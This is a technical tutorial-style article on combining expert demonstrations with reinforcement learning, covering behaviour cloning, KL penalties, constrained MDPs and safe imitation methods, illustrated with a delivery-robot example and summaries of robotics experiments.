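# Using expert demonstrations in reinforcement learning: behaviour cloning, likelihood and KL regularisation, and their limits

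## Experts, demonstrations and the two stages of training

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In imitation learning, the agent instead learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert performing the task.

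Engineers often train an agent in two stages. The agent first learns offline, copying recordings of an expert without interacting with the environment. It then learns online by trial and error, commonly with an extra term in its objective that keeps its behaviour close to the expert's. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) describes copying followed by reinforcement learning as standard practice in fields from robotics to language models.

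The expert can be a trained policy instead of a person. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot hand four tasks and recorded people in virtual reality for three of them. People found the fourth task, turning a pen in the fingers, hard to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so the expert was a policy that had already learned the task by RL.

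### States, actions, returns and critics

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, which contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it chooses an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. In the robot-arm simulations in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017), the agent sees the positions of the objects on a table. Its action is four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart the fingers should be. It chooses a new action fifty times a second.

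A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and a randomised policy spreads it over several. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions. It often has no rewards, because a recording of someone's movements does not include a score for each one.

The horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which the agent's performance counts, and the return is the total reward over those steps. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

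$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Nair and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.98, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 13% as much as an immediate one. Since both the policy and the environment can be random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes.

Many agents also learn a critic. This is an estimate, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to policy $\pi$. Its usefulness comes from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

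$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next action in the next state, so the agent can correct its estimate after every step without waiting for the task to end. It can then shift its policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values.

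### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

Most real tasks include things to avoid as well as things to achieve. A designer could simply subtract points from the reward for each collision. The alternative is to keep a second account. In a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that researchers usually credit to Altman's work of 1999, every action has a reward $r(s,a)$ and also a cost $c(s,a)$, which is zero or positive and counts unsafe events. Each has its own expected total. In the notation of *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), these are $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$, and the problem is

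$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that respects the limit is feasible. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among the feasible ones, however much reward the others offer.

The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a collision in any particular episode. If each collision counts as 1 and $d$ is 0.1, the constraint allows an average of one collision every ten episodes. A guarantee for every run requires a different constraint.

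### A delivery robot with one choice

A small example shows how the constraint affects an expert. A delivery robot makes one decision per trip. It can take a short cut through a busy yard, detour around it, or wait.

| Action | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 10 | 0.3 (cost 1 with probability 0.3) |
| Detour | 8 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The reward-maximising expert ignores cost and takes the short cut on every trip. It earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 0.3.

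With a cost limit of 0.1, the expert never waits, since the detour is equally safe and gives 8 more reward. If the robot takes the short cut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise, the expected reward is $10p+8(1-p)=8+2p$ and the expected cost is $0.3p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the expert should raise $p$ until the expected cost reaches the limit, at $p=1/3$. The safety-constrained expert therefore takes the short cut one time in three and the detour two times in three, for an expected reward of about 8.67.

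The robot has to act at random, in fixed proportions. Of the three deterministic policies, always taking the short cut breaks the limit, always waiting earns nothing, and always taking the detour earns 8, two thirds of a point short of the best. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes, following Altman, that constrained problems in general may have no deterministic optimal policy, so the search has to include randomised ones. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves, for a continuous-time version of the problem, that with $N$ cost limits some mixture of $N+1$ stationary policies (policies that do not change over time) is optimal. The robot has one limit and mixes two policies.

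Randomising is not always necessary. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that deterministic optimal policies exist in a class of problems with "atomless" transitions, where no single next state has positive probability. Intuitively, the policy can then use the randomness in the environment instead of randomising its own actions. If the robot's state included the exact time it left the depot, for example, it could take the short cut whenever it left in the first third of a minute. A robot with one state and three actions has no such source of randomness.

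The example also shows why it helps to keep cost separate from reward. Suppose the designer instead subtracted a fixed penalty per unit of cost from the reward. The short cut would then be worth 10 minus 0.3 times the penalty, and the detour would be worth 8. The two tie at a penalty of about 6.67. The agent always takes the short cut if the penalty is lower than that, and always takes the detour if it is higher. At exactly that penalty, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the one-in-three mixture over any other.

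In the recordings, a short cut by the safety-constrained expert looks exactly like one by the reward-maximising expert. A learner can distinguish the two experts only by how often each takes short cuts over many trips.

### Log-likelihood and KL divergence

Copying an expert requires a measure of how well a policy matches the recordings. The standard measure is the log-likelihood, which is the sum over the dataset $D$ of the log-probability that the policy gives to each action the expert took.

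$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Probabilities are at most 1, so each log-probability is at most zero, and a total closer to zero means a better match. Suppose the recordings show one trip by the short cut and two by the detour. A policy that chooses each route with equal probability scores $3\ln(1/2)\approx-2.08$. A policy that takes the short cut a third of the time scores $\ln(1/3)+2\ln(2/3)\approx-1.91$, which is the highest possible score. In its usual form, behaviour cloning searches for the policy with the highest log-likelihood.

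The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two policies directly, without a dataset. In a given state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}$$

To compute the KL divergence of one policy from another, we draw actions from the first policy, divide each action's probability under the first policy by its probability under the second, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

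The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With the reward-maximising expert first and the safety-constrained expert second, the divergence is $\ln 3\approx1.10$, because the first always takes the short cut and the second takes it with probability one third. In the reverse order, the divergence is infinite. The safety-constrained expert takes the detour on two trips in three, but the reward-maximising expert gives it probability zero, which puts a zero in the denominator of the ratio.

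This asymmetry matters when the divergence is used as a penalty. A KL penalty in online training normally puts the agent's policy first and a fixed reference policy, usually the clone, second. The agent is therefore penalised much more for taking actions that the reference rarely takes than for dropping actions that it often takes. If the reference is a perfect clone of the safety-constrained expert, an agent that never takes the detour has a divergence of only 1.10, even though its expected cost triples from 0.1 to 0.3. If the reference is a perfect clone of the reward-maximising expert, which never takes the detour, taking it even once in a hundred trips makes the divergence infinite. Real clones seldom give any action a probability of exactly zero, but a milder asymmetry remains.

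Cloning runs the other way round. Given plenty of demonstrations, the policy with the highest log-likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence when the expert comes first. When a task has many steps, the order also decides which states count. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines a trajectory KL divergence by adding up the step-by-step divergences along the path that the first policy takes:

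$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{traj}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(s_h)\,\|\,\pi'_h(s_h)\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the horizon. If the expert comes first, a disagreement in a state the expert never visits adds nothing, even if the agent spends most of its time there.

### Why the two stages go together

Cloning learns from demonstrations, so it doesn't need a reward function. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that showing a robot how to grasp something is often easy, while writing down a reward for good grasping is hard. Cloning also removes the need for exploration, which means trying actions to find out what they do. This tends to make training more stable and reduce the amount of data it needs. It also spares a physical robot the accidents that exploration can cause, such as falling down stairs.

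Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so the agent cannot distinguish good demonstrations from clumsy ones or learn from its own successes and failures. At best it matches the expert, and it often does worse because small mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

RL can surpass the expert because it optimises the task itself, but it has to find some reward first. Many robotics tasks have a sparse reward, one that changes only when the robot succeeds. Nair and colleagues gave their robot arm a reward of 0 when the object was within 5 centimetres of its target and −1 at every other step. Lifting a block to a point in the air requires grasping it, and random movements almost never produce a grasp. An agent that never grasps the block receives −1 at every step and has nothing to learn from. The difficulty grows with the horizon, because a longer task needs more lucky steps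 in a row. Designers can avoid this problem with a shaped reward, which gives points for partial progress, but shaping takes a lot of manual work and can lead the agent to a mediocre solution.

Combining demonstrations with RL makes sense because demonstrations bring the agent to the region where rewards occur, and RL can improve its behaviour from there.

### From ALVINN to robot hands

Accounts of behaviour cloning usually begin with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction. In *ALVINN*, a paper he presented in 1988, he mentioned learning from a human driver only as a hope. He had done this by 1990, and *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that could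 steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour after training on about five minutes of a person's driving.

RL with demonstrations became popular in the 2010s, but Schaal had already tried it in 1996, in *Learning From Demonstration*, with mixed results. On a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing up and balance, a policy that started from five demonstrations could swing the pendulum up at once, but took as long to learn to balance it as a policy that started from scratch. On a real robot arm, a 30-second demonstration reduced the number of trials needed to learn pole balancing from 10–20 to one. The gain came from using the demonstration to learn how the pole moves, not from copying the teacher's actions. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) reported in *Robot learning from demonstration* that mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough for a robot to swing up a pendulum.

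The best-known success of the two-stage recipe is AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, which learned to predict 30 million expert moves before it improved by playing against itself. Several papers in 2017 tested the combination more systematically. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained agents on 42 Atari games, starting from small sets of human play. Over the first million steps, their agent did better than a strong pure-RL agent on 41 of the games, and the pure-RL agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Their agent beat pure imitation on 39 games but beat the best human demonstration on only 14.

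Rajeswaran and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of training time. They first trained their agent to clone 25 demonstrations per task, then continued with RL, using only the sparse reward and a term that favoured the demonstrated actions. The figures below are hours of simulated robot time until the hand succeeded on 90% of attempts.

| Task | Demonstrations, sparse reward | RL from scratch, shaped reward | RL from scratch, sparse reward |
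|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The cloned policies usually failed on their own. A typical one could pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. On three of the four tasks, neither cloning alone nor RL alone made much progress with the sparse reward, but the combination learned within a few hours. The pen result makes the method look somewhat faster than it is, since the 3.3 hours exclude the long RL run with a shaped reward that produced the expert.

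Theory also supports the speed-up. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* studies an agent that clones the expert and then learns online under a KL penalty towards the clone. It proves that the number of online episodes sufficient to come within a given margin of the best policy is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves that number. The proof assumes that the expert is close to optimal, which is a strong assumption when the expert is a person wearing a virtual-reality headset.

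Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, call pretraining followed by RL the predominant approach. Sparse rewards remain a problem even for an agent that starts from a capable cloned policy, and an engineer with a mediocre one can always record more demonstrations instead of using RL. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) treats it as an open question whether RL or more demonstrations would need less data. It addresses sparse rewards by inferring a denser reward from the demonstrations. Using this reward, a real robot arm went from its cloned policy to success at a manipulation task in under 30 minutes of practice.

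## Choosing the expert and the demonstrations

An engineer who wants to record demonstrations must first choose the expert. On a task with hazards, an RL agent and a human can behave very differently. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals or pushing objects and incurs a cost for touching hazards or crossing boundaries. On one navigation task, an RL agent trained only to maximise reward earned 27.5 per episode with a cost of 49, while a person steering the same robot from a keyboard earned 11.4 with a cost of 0.

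### What the recordings contain and leave out

Recordings of a reward-maximising expert show how to get a high reward, but they also include the unsafe actions that raised it. Without cost labels to mark those actions, behaviour cloning imitates a collision like any other step, so even a perfect clone collides as often as the expert did.

Demonstrations from a safety-constrained expert show acceptable behaviour, but how safe that behaviour is depends on the cost limit. In *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024) produced expert trajectories by solving constrained RL problems. These experts still incurred costs of about 51 per episode on a simple navigation task and 197 on one with buttons to press, so they are unsuitable for cloning if no collisions are acceptable.

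An expert with no violations causes a different problem, because its demonstrations don't show how to recover from an unsafe state. If the expert driver never leaves the road, a learner that drifts off it by mistake has no example of how to get back.

The recordings also leave out the expert's reasons. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section has a cost limit of zero and can also cross some grass, which is safe but slow and earns a reward of 6. The expert takes the detour, which earns 8, on every trip. It avoids the short cut because of the collisions and the grass because of the lower reward, but the recordings contain neither route, and a clone learns to avoid both.

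This does no harm until something changes. If the owner paves the grass and a crossing now earns 9, an agent that treats every unrecorded route as dangerous will keep taking the detour, while one that treats unrecorded routes as merely unprofitable will switch to the short cut once it discovers online that the short cut earns 10.

### Labelling the costs

The most direct remedy is to measure the cost. Shao and colleagues assume that sensors report the cost of each step but that nobody has written down the limit. An electric vehicle, for example, may report its battery temperature without anyone having specified the safe range. They use the expert's own average cost as the limit, so the agent has to match the expert's behaviour subject to

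$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_E)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. To measure the match they borrow from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to tell the agent's states and actions from the expert's, and rewards the agent for steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Unlike behaviour cloning, it needs practice in the environment.

Shao and colleagues tested three versions of their method on 12 simulated tasks, with 10 expert trajectories per task and five training runs per method. The table covers five of the tasks. Each cell shows the share of the expert's reward that the agent recovered, followed by how far the agent's cost exceeded the expert's. The last column is for the version that did best overall, which adjusts the penalty on cost using held-out data.

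| Task | Expert's cost | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Cost-constrained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 51 | 81%, 0 | 95%, 7 | 95%, 0 |
| Car robot, pressing buttons | 197 | 57%, 0.1 | 61%, 18 | 52%, 13 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 548 | 71%, 393 | 95%, 392 | 81%, 0 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 653 | 87%, 214 | 96%, 242 | 86%, 0 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 207 | 32%, 0 | 123%, 74 | 96%, 3 |

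GAIL usually came closest to the expert's reward, but it exceeded the expert's cost on all 12 tasks. Its objective does not penalise dangerous mismatches more than harmless ones. Behaviour cloning exceeded the expert's cost on seven tasks. Some of its successes on the other five are weak evidence of safe behaviour, because a humanoid that recovers only a third of the expert's reward may fall over before it can do anything unsafe. The cost-constrained method stayed within the expert's cost on six tasks, exceeded it by less than 3 on five, and exceeded it by more on the task with the car and buttons.

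These results require a working cost sensor throughout training, and the agent has to practise in the environment before it learns to stay within the limit. The method also accepts as much risk as the expert did, because the limit is set to the cost the expert incurred.

### Adding bad trajectories to good ones

Another remedy is to give the learner examples of what to avoid. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, call a trajectory good if its reward reaches a threshold and its cost stays within the limit. They call it bad if its reward falls below a second threshold or its cost exceeds the limit. The simplest way to use both sets is to extend behaviour cloning:

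$$\max_\pi\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\Big[\sum\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\Big[\sum\phi\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two sets, and $\phi$ keeps the log-probability within a finite range. Without $\phi$, the learner could raise its score without limit by driving the probability of a single bad action towards zero, and little else would affect what it learned.

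On the two tasks where Hoang and colleagues tried this version, it produced policies that were either unsafe or low in reward. Ordinary cloning of good trajectories earned the highest reward but exceeded the cost limit, even though every trajectory it copied had stayed within it.

Their main method, SIM (self-imitation), uses how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. It trains a classifier to separate bad steps from a pool containing good steps and the agent's own steps, then steers the agent away from steps that resemble the bad ones. A trajectory that ends in a collision consists mostly of ordinary driving, which also appears in the pool, so SIM penalises only the steps that are more common in the bad set.

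SIM uses the agent's own trajectories rather than an outside expert's. Hoang and colleagues first trained a policy with a loose cost limit of 28 to generate many high-scoring and unsafe trajectories. They then applied SIM with a limit of 18, sorting new trajectories into the good and bad sets as training continued. On six Safety Gym tasks (an earlier name for the same family of simulations), with six training runs each, SIM earned more reward than four established constrained RL methods while staying within the limit. Versions that used only good or only bad trajectories did worse on the two tasks where the researchers compared them.

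SIM needs a way to judge each trajectory. Hoang and colleagues used measured rewards and costs, though their theory also allows an overseer who only marks violations. SIM also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds safely. If the limit is so strict that feasible trajectories are hard to generate, the good set stays empty and the method fails.

Bad examples can also help an agent that never practises. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called ContraDICE with one expert trajectory, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled pool. Across 18 datasets, ContraDICE averaged 94.1 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, against 78.8 for the same method without the bad trajectories. Cloning the single expert trajectory scored 2.9. An older method with a simple change to use bad data scored only 9.2, so the gain depends heavily on the algorithm.

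"Bad" in that experiment meant low-scoring, and the researchers did not measure costs. The result is encouraging for learning from contrast in general, but it provides little evidence about safety. Unsafe examples are also harder to collect outside a simulator, because recording a crash requires crashing a real robot.

### Inferring the constraint from what the expert avoids

An engineer who knows the reward function can learn something about the constraint from the expert's choices. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but there is a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge. An agent that also sees the expert give up reward by taking the longer route can infer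 that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

To make this precise, they assume that the expert prefers high-reward trajectories, avoids a forbidden set $C$ of states and actions, and otherwise chooses with some randomness:

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ avoids }C]}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau'\text{ avoids }C]}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids the forbidden set and 0 otherwise, and a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent expert. The learner looks for the $C$ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

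For the delivery robot with $\beta=1$, the unpaved grass and no option to wait, the formula gives the detour a probability of about 12% if nothing is forbidden, since the short cut earns more. Forbidding the short cut raises this to 88%. The expert's consistent detours are therefore strong evidence that the short cut is forbidden.

Forbidding the grass as well raises the probability of the demonstrations to 100%, even though the grass is safe. Under this model, banning something the expert never did can only make the demonstrations more probable. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the size of the forbidden set to discourage needless bans.

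For larger problems, a neural network that estimates whether each step is permitted replaces the list of forbidden steps. Training alternates between teaching the agent to maximise reward under the current estimate of the constraint and lowering the network's estimate for steps that the agent takes but the expert doesn't.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards, with a hidden rule against going too far back. Agents trained with the method matched the expert, as did agents trained with a variant of GAIL. When the researchers transferred the constraints learned on the Ant to a different robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs, only the constraint from their method allowed expert-level performance. The other constraints prevented violations by forbidding so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots trained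 without any constraint.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* why demonstrations of a single task are often not enough to learn a safety constraint. Many RL algorithms encourage randomness, so the learner visits every reachable state at least occasionally. The easiest way to separate the learner from the expert is then to forbid every state the expert didn't visit. This constraint may do no harm on the original task but be useless on a new one.

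Their solution is to collect demonstrations of several tasks that share the same hazards but have different rewards. Suppose the delivery robot gets a second customer on the far side of the grass, so that crossing the grass becomes the most rewarding route. If the expert still goes round, the grass is probably forbidden, whereas crossing it would show that it is allowed.

To identify a constraint completely, the proof by Kim and colleagues requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are pairs of states and actions. Each expert must also be able to earn more reward if the constraint is lifted. A robot with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10,000 such experts. But an agent doesn't need to learn about hazards it has no reason to approach. Kim and colleagues also prove that a moderate number of tasks is enough for good average performance and safety if new tasks resemble the old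 ones.

They tested this in a maze where a simulated ant could walk through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. The learner received expert demonstrations of ten tasks, each with its own start and goal, and had to work out where the walls were. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them afterwards also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the agents matched the experts' reward and violations.

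This is probably the best way to find out why the expert avoided something, but the engineer must know the reward for every task and have reason to believe that the same constraint applies to all of them. The learner also has to solve a constrained RL problem for every task each time it revises the constraint.

### Matching the expert without recovering a cost function

An agent can also stay close to the expert while it pursues reward, without an explicit constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, did this with SCOPIL, which maximises reward while keeping the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions high. In a game where the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole, they marked two forbidden zones and recorded 40 games as demonstrations. SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, against 1.54 for inverse constrained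 RL and 1.99 for an agent that ignored the constraints. But the test games began from the same positions as the demonstrations, which makes staying close to the expert unusually easy.

SafeQIL, the 2026 method from the same two researchers, is also meant to handle unfamiliar states. A classifier estimates how much each state resembles the demonstrated ones. In familiar states, the critic learns from the task reward. In unfamiliar states, a penalty replaces the reward, and the algorithm discourages the critic from assigning a higher value than it gives to the most similar demonstrated state. Actions that lead back to familiar states still gain value, so the agent can learn to recover even though no demonstration shows a recovery.

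Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained every method three times. The learners had access to rewards but not costs. Each cell below gives reward, then cost. VICRL is a later variant of inverse constrained RL.

| Task | Human | Reward-only RL | SafeQIL | VICRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 7.2, 45 |
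| Point robot, circling | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 11.9, 34 |
| Car robot, pressing buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 0.1, 98 |
| Car robot, pushing a box | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 0.8, 88 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros emphasise that SafeQIL reduced cost on every task, by 30% to 92% compared with reward-only RL. It had the lowest cost on only one task. VICRL had lower cost on the other three, but its rewards were very low on both car tasks. None of the methods produced a safe policy, even with forty human demonstrations that incurred no cost. Every learner incurred some cost on every task, and none came near the human reward on the two car tasks.

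### What to check before training

The experiments above used between one and 40 expert trajectories per task, which suggests that a small set can be useful. A larger set is not necessarily better. When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased their sets from 40 to 320 demonstrations on two of the tasks, most methods got worse. SafeQIL's cost on the box-pushing task rose from 57 to 77, with a peak of 100 at 160 demonstrations, even though the demonstrators' average reward increased as the set grew.

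Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that people's strategies drifted between recording sessions and left the learner with conflicting actions for similar states. With three training runs per setting, this is only a plausible guess, but an engineer can easily check for such drift by recording which session each trajectory came from and training on one session at a time to see whether the results differ.

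The range of states the demonstrations cover probably matters more than the number of demonstrations. They should include the range of starting positions the agent will face, and some should pass close to the hazards. The agent can learn nothing about the constraint from an expert who never has to give up reward to stay safe. If the demonstrations don't show the expert recovering from mistakes, the engineer can start some recordings from awkward positions, such as a robot already drifting towards a wall, and let the expert correct the mistake.

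The expert's reward and cost need to be checked separately, because an expert that earns a high reward can still be unsafe. An expert that makes some mistakes can still be useful. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions and still learned policies that earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. Their method could use the known reward to improve on the expert, which plain behaviour cloning cannot do. A weak expert can also hold back later online training if the imitation term is too strong.

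Finally, the engineer should ask whether the expert saw anything that the agent will not. In the example of the two bridges, only the expert knows about the lion, but the lion stays put, so the agent can safely learn to avoid the lower bridge. Now suppose that the lion moves between the bridges at random and only the expert can see it. The recordings then show the expert using each bridge half the time and never meeting the lion. A perfect clone also uses each bridge half the time, but it can't see where the lion is, so it meets the lion on half of its crossings.

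More recordings of the same kind would not help. The engineer has to either give the agent the missing observation or withhold it from the expert, who would then have to demonstrate a method that works without it. Before recording the full set, it is worth running a few trials with the expert restricted to the agent's sensors. If the expert performs much worse under this restriction, the agent probably will too.

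## Cloning the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem. Each recorded step becomes a training example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Given $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, the learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}$$

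This is the log-likelihood from the first section with its sign reversed, so minimising one maximises the other.

### The loss for discrete and continuous actions

For a discrete choice, such as the delivery robot's three options, a neural network usually gives each action a score $z_a(s)$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

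A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that action 0.01, so the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so the policy needs a probability density instead. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. For a single number $a$, the loss at one step is

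$$\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma(s)^2}+\log\sigma(s)+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

If $\sigma$ is constant, cloning reduces to minimising the squared error between the expert's action and the predicted mean. If the network also learns $\sigma$, it learns a wide Gaussian where the expert's actions vary and a narrow one where they are predictable. Training fits $\sigma$ only in demonstrated states, so $\sigma$ can be much too small elsewhere, which causes problems when the clone is used as a reference policy.

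A Gaussian has only one peak. Suppose an expert driver passes a post on the left half the time and on the right half the time, with steering angles of −1 and +1. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0, so its most likely action is to drive straight into the post. Robotics engineers often use more flexible models for this reason. One example is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in several steps and can represent both steering left and steering right.

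### Cloning the delivery robot

Suppose an engineer records twenty trips by the safety-constrained expert with a cost limit of 0.1, and gets 7 short cuts, 13 detours and no waits. The policy with the lowest log loss on these recordings copies their proportions exactly, so it gives waiting a probability of zero. One wait in a held-out recording would then make the held-out loss infinite, and a later KL penalty would be infinite for any agent with a nonzero probability of waiting.

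*Demonstration-Regularized RL* avoids the zero by adding $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ to the loss for every state and action. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary recording of each action. If the recordings contain $N(s)$ visits to a state and $N(s,a)$ uses of an action there, and the agent has $A$ actions, the clone is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

| Action | Times recorded | Expert's probability | Clone's probability |
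|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 7 | 1/3 ≈ 33.3% | 8/23 ≈ 34.8% |
| Detour | 13 | 2/3 ≈ 66.7% | 14/23 ≈ 60.9% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1/23 ≈ 4.3% |

The clone's expected cost is $0.3\times 8/23\approx0.104$, just over the limit. Because the clone sometimes waits, its expected reward is 8.35, compared with the expert's 8.67.

The excess is small, but an expert that operates exactly at its limit leaves the clone no room for error. Seven short cuts is as close as twenty trips can come to the expert's true rate of one in three. With six, the clone's cost would have been 0.091, which is within the limit. The expert takes seven or more short cuts in about 52% of sets of twenty trips, so roughly half of the clones trained this way exceed the limit. More recordings shrink the typical excess, but about half of the clones still exceed the limit. A simple precaution is to record the expert under a stricter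 limit than the agent has to meet.

The clone's behaviour also depends on how the engineer runs it. Engineers often remove the randomness from a trained policy by always taking its most probable action. Foster and colleagues did this to make the experts in their experiments deterministic. It would be safe for the robot above, since its most probable action is the detour.

If the cost limit is raised to 0.2, the expert takes the short cut two times in three, for an expected cost of 0.2. A clone that has learned these probabilities perfectly but always takes the most likely action takes the short cut on every trip, at a cost of 0.3, which is over the limit. A clone of a safety-constrained expert should therefore sample from its learned probabilities, unless the engineer has measured the cost of the deterministic version and found it acceptable.

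### What the held-out loss misses

To check for overfitting, the engineer sets some demonstrations aside, measures the log loss on them during training and stops when it no longer falls. It is best to hold out whole trajectories, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and splitting the steps at random puts near-copies of the training data in the validation set.

The average loss can be misleading even in a one-step task. When the expert acts at random, no policy can have an average loss of zero. For the robot's expert with the limit of 0.1, a perfect clone averages 0.637 per trip and the smoothed clone above averages 0.683. A clone that chooses between the short cut and the detour with equal probability averages only slightly more, 0.693, but its expected cost is 0.15, which is 50% above the limit.

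A bigger problem arises in longer tasks, where the clone's own actions determine which states it meets, but the held-out states come from the expert's runs. How much this matters depends on the task and the data. In a simulated walking task, Foster and colleagues found that held-out log loss predicted reward well over the course of a training run. Held-out squared error predicted it less well, and some policies with about the same error earned quite different rewards.

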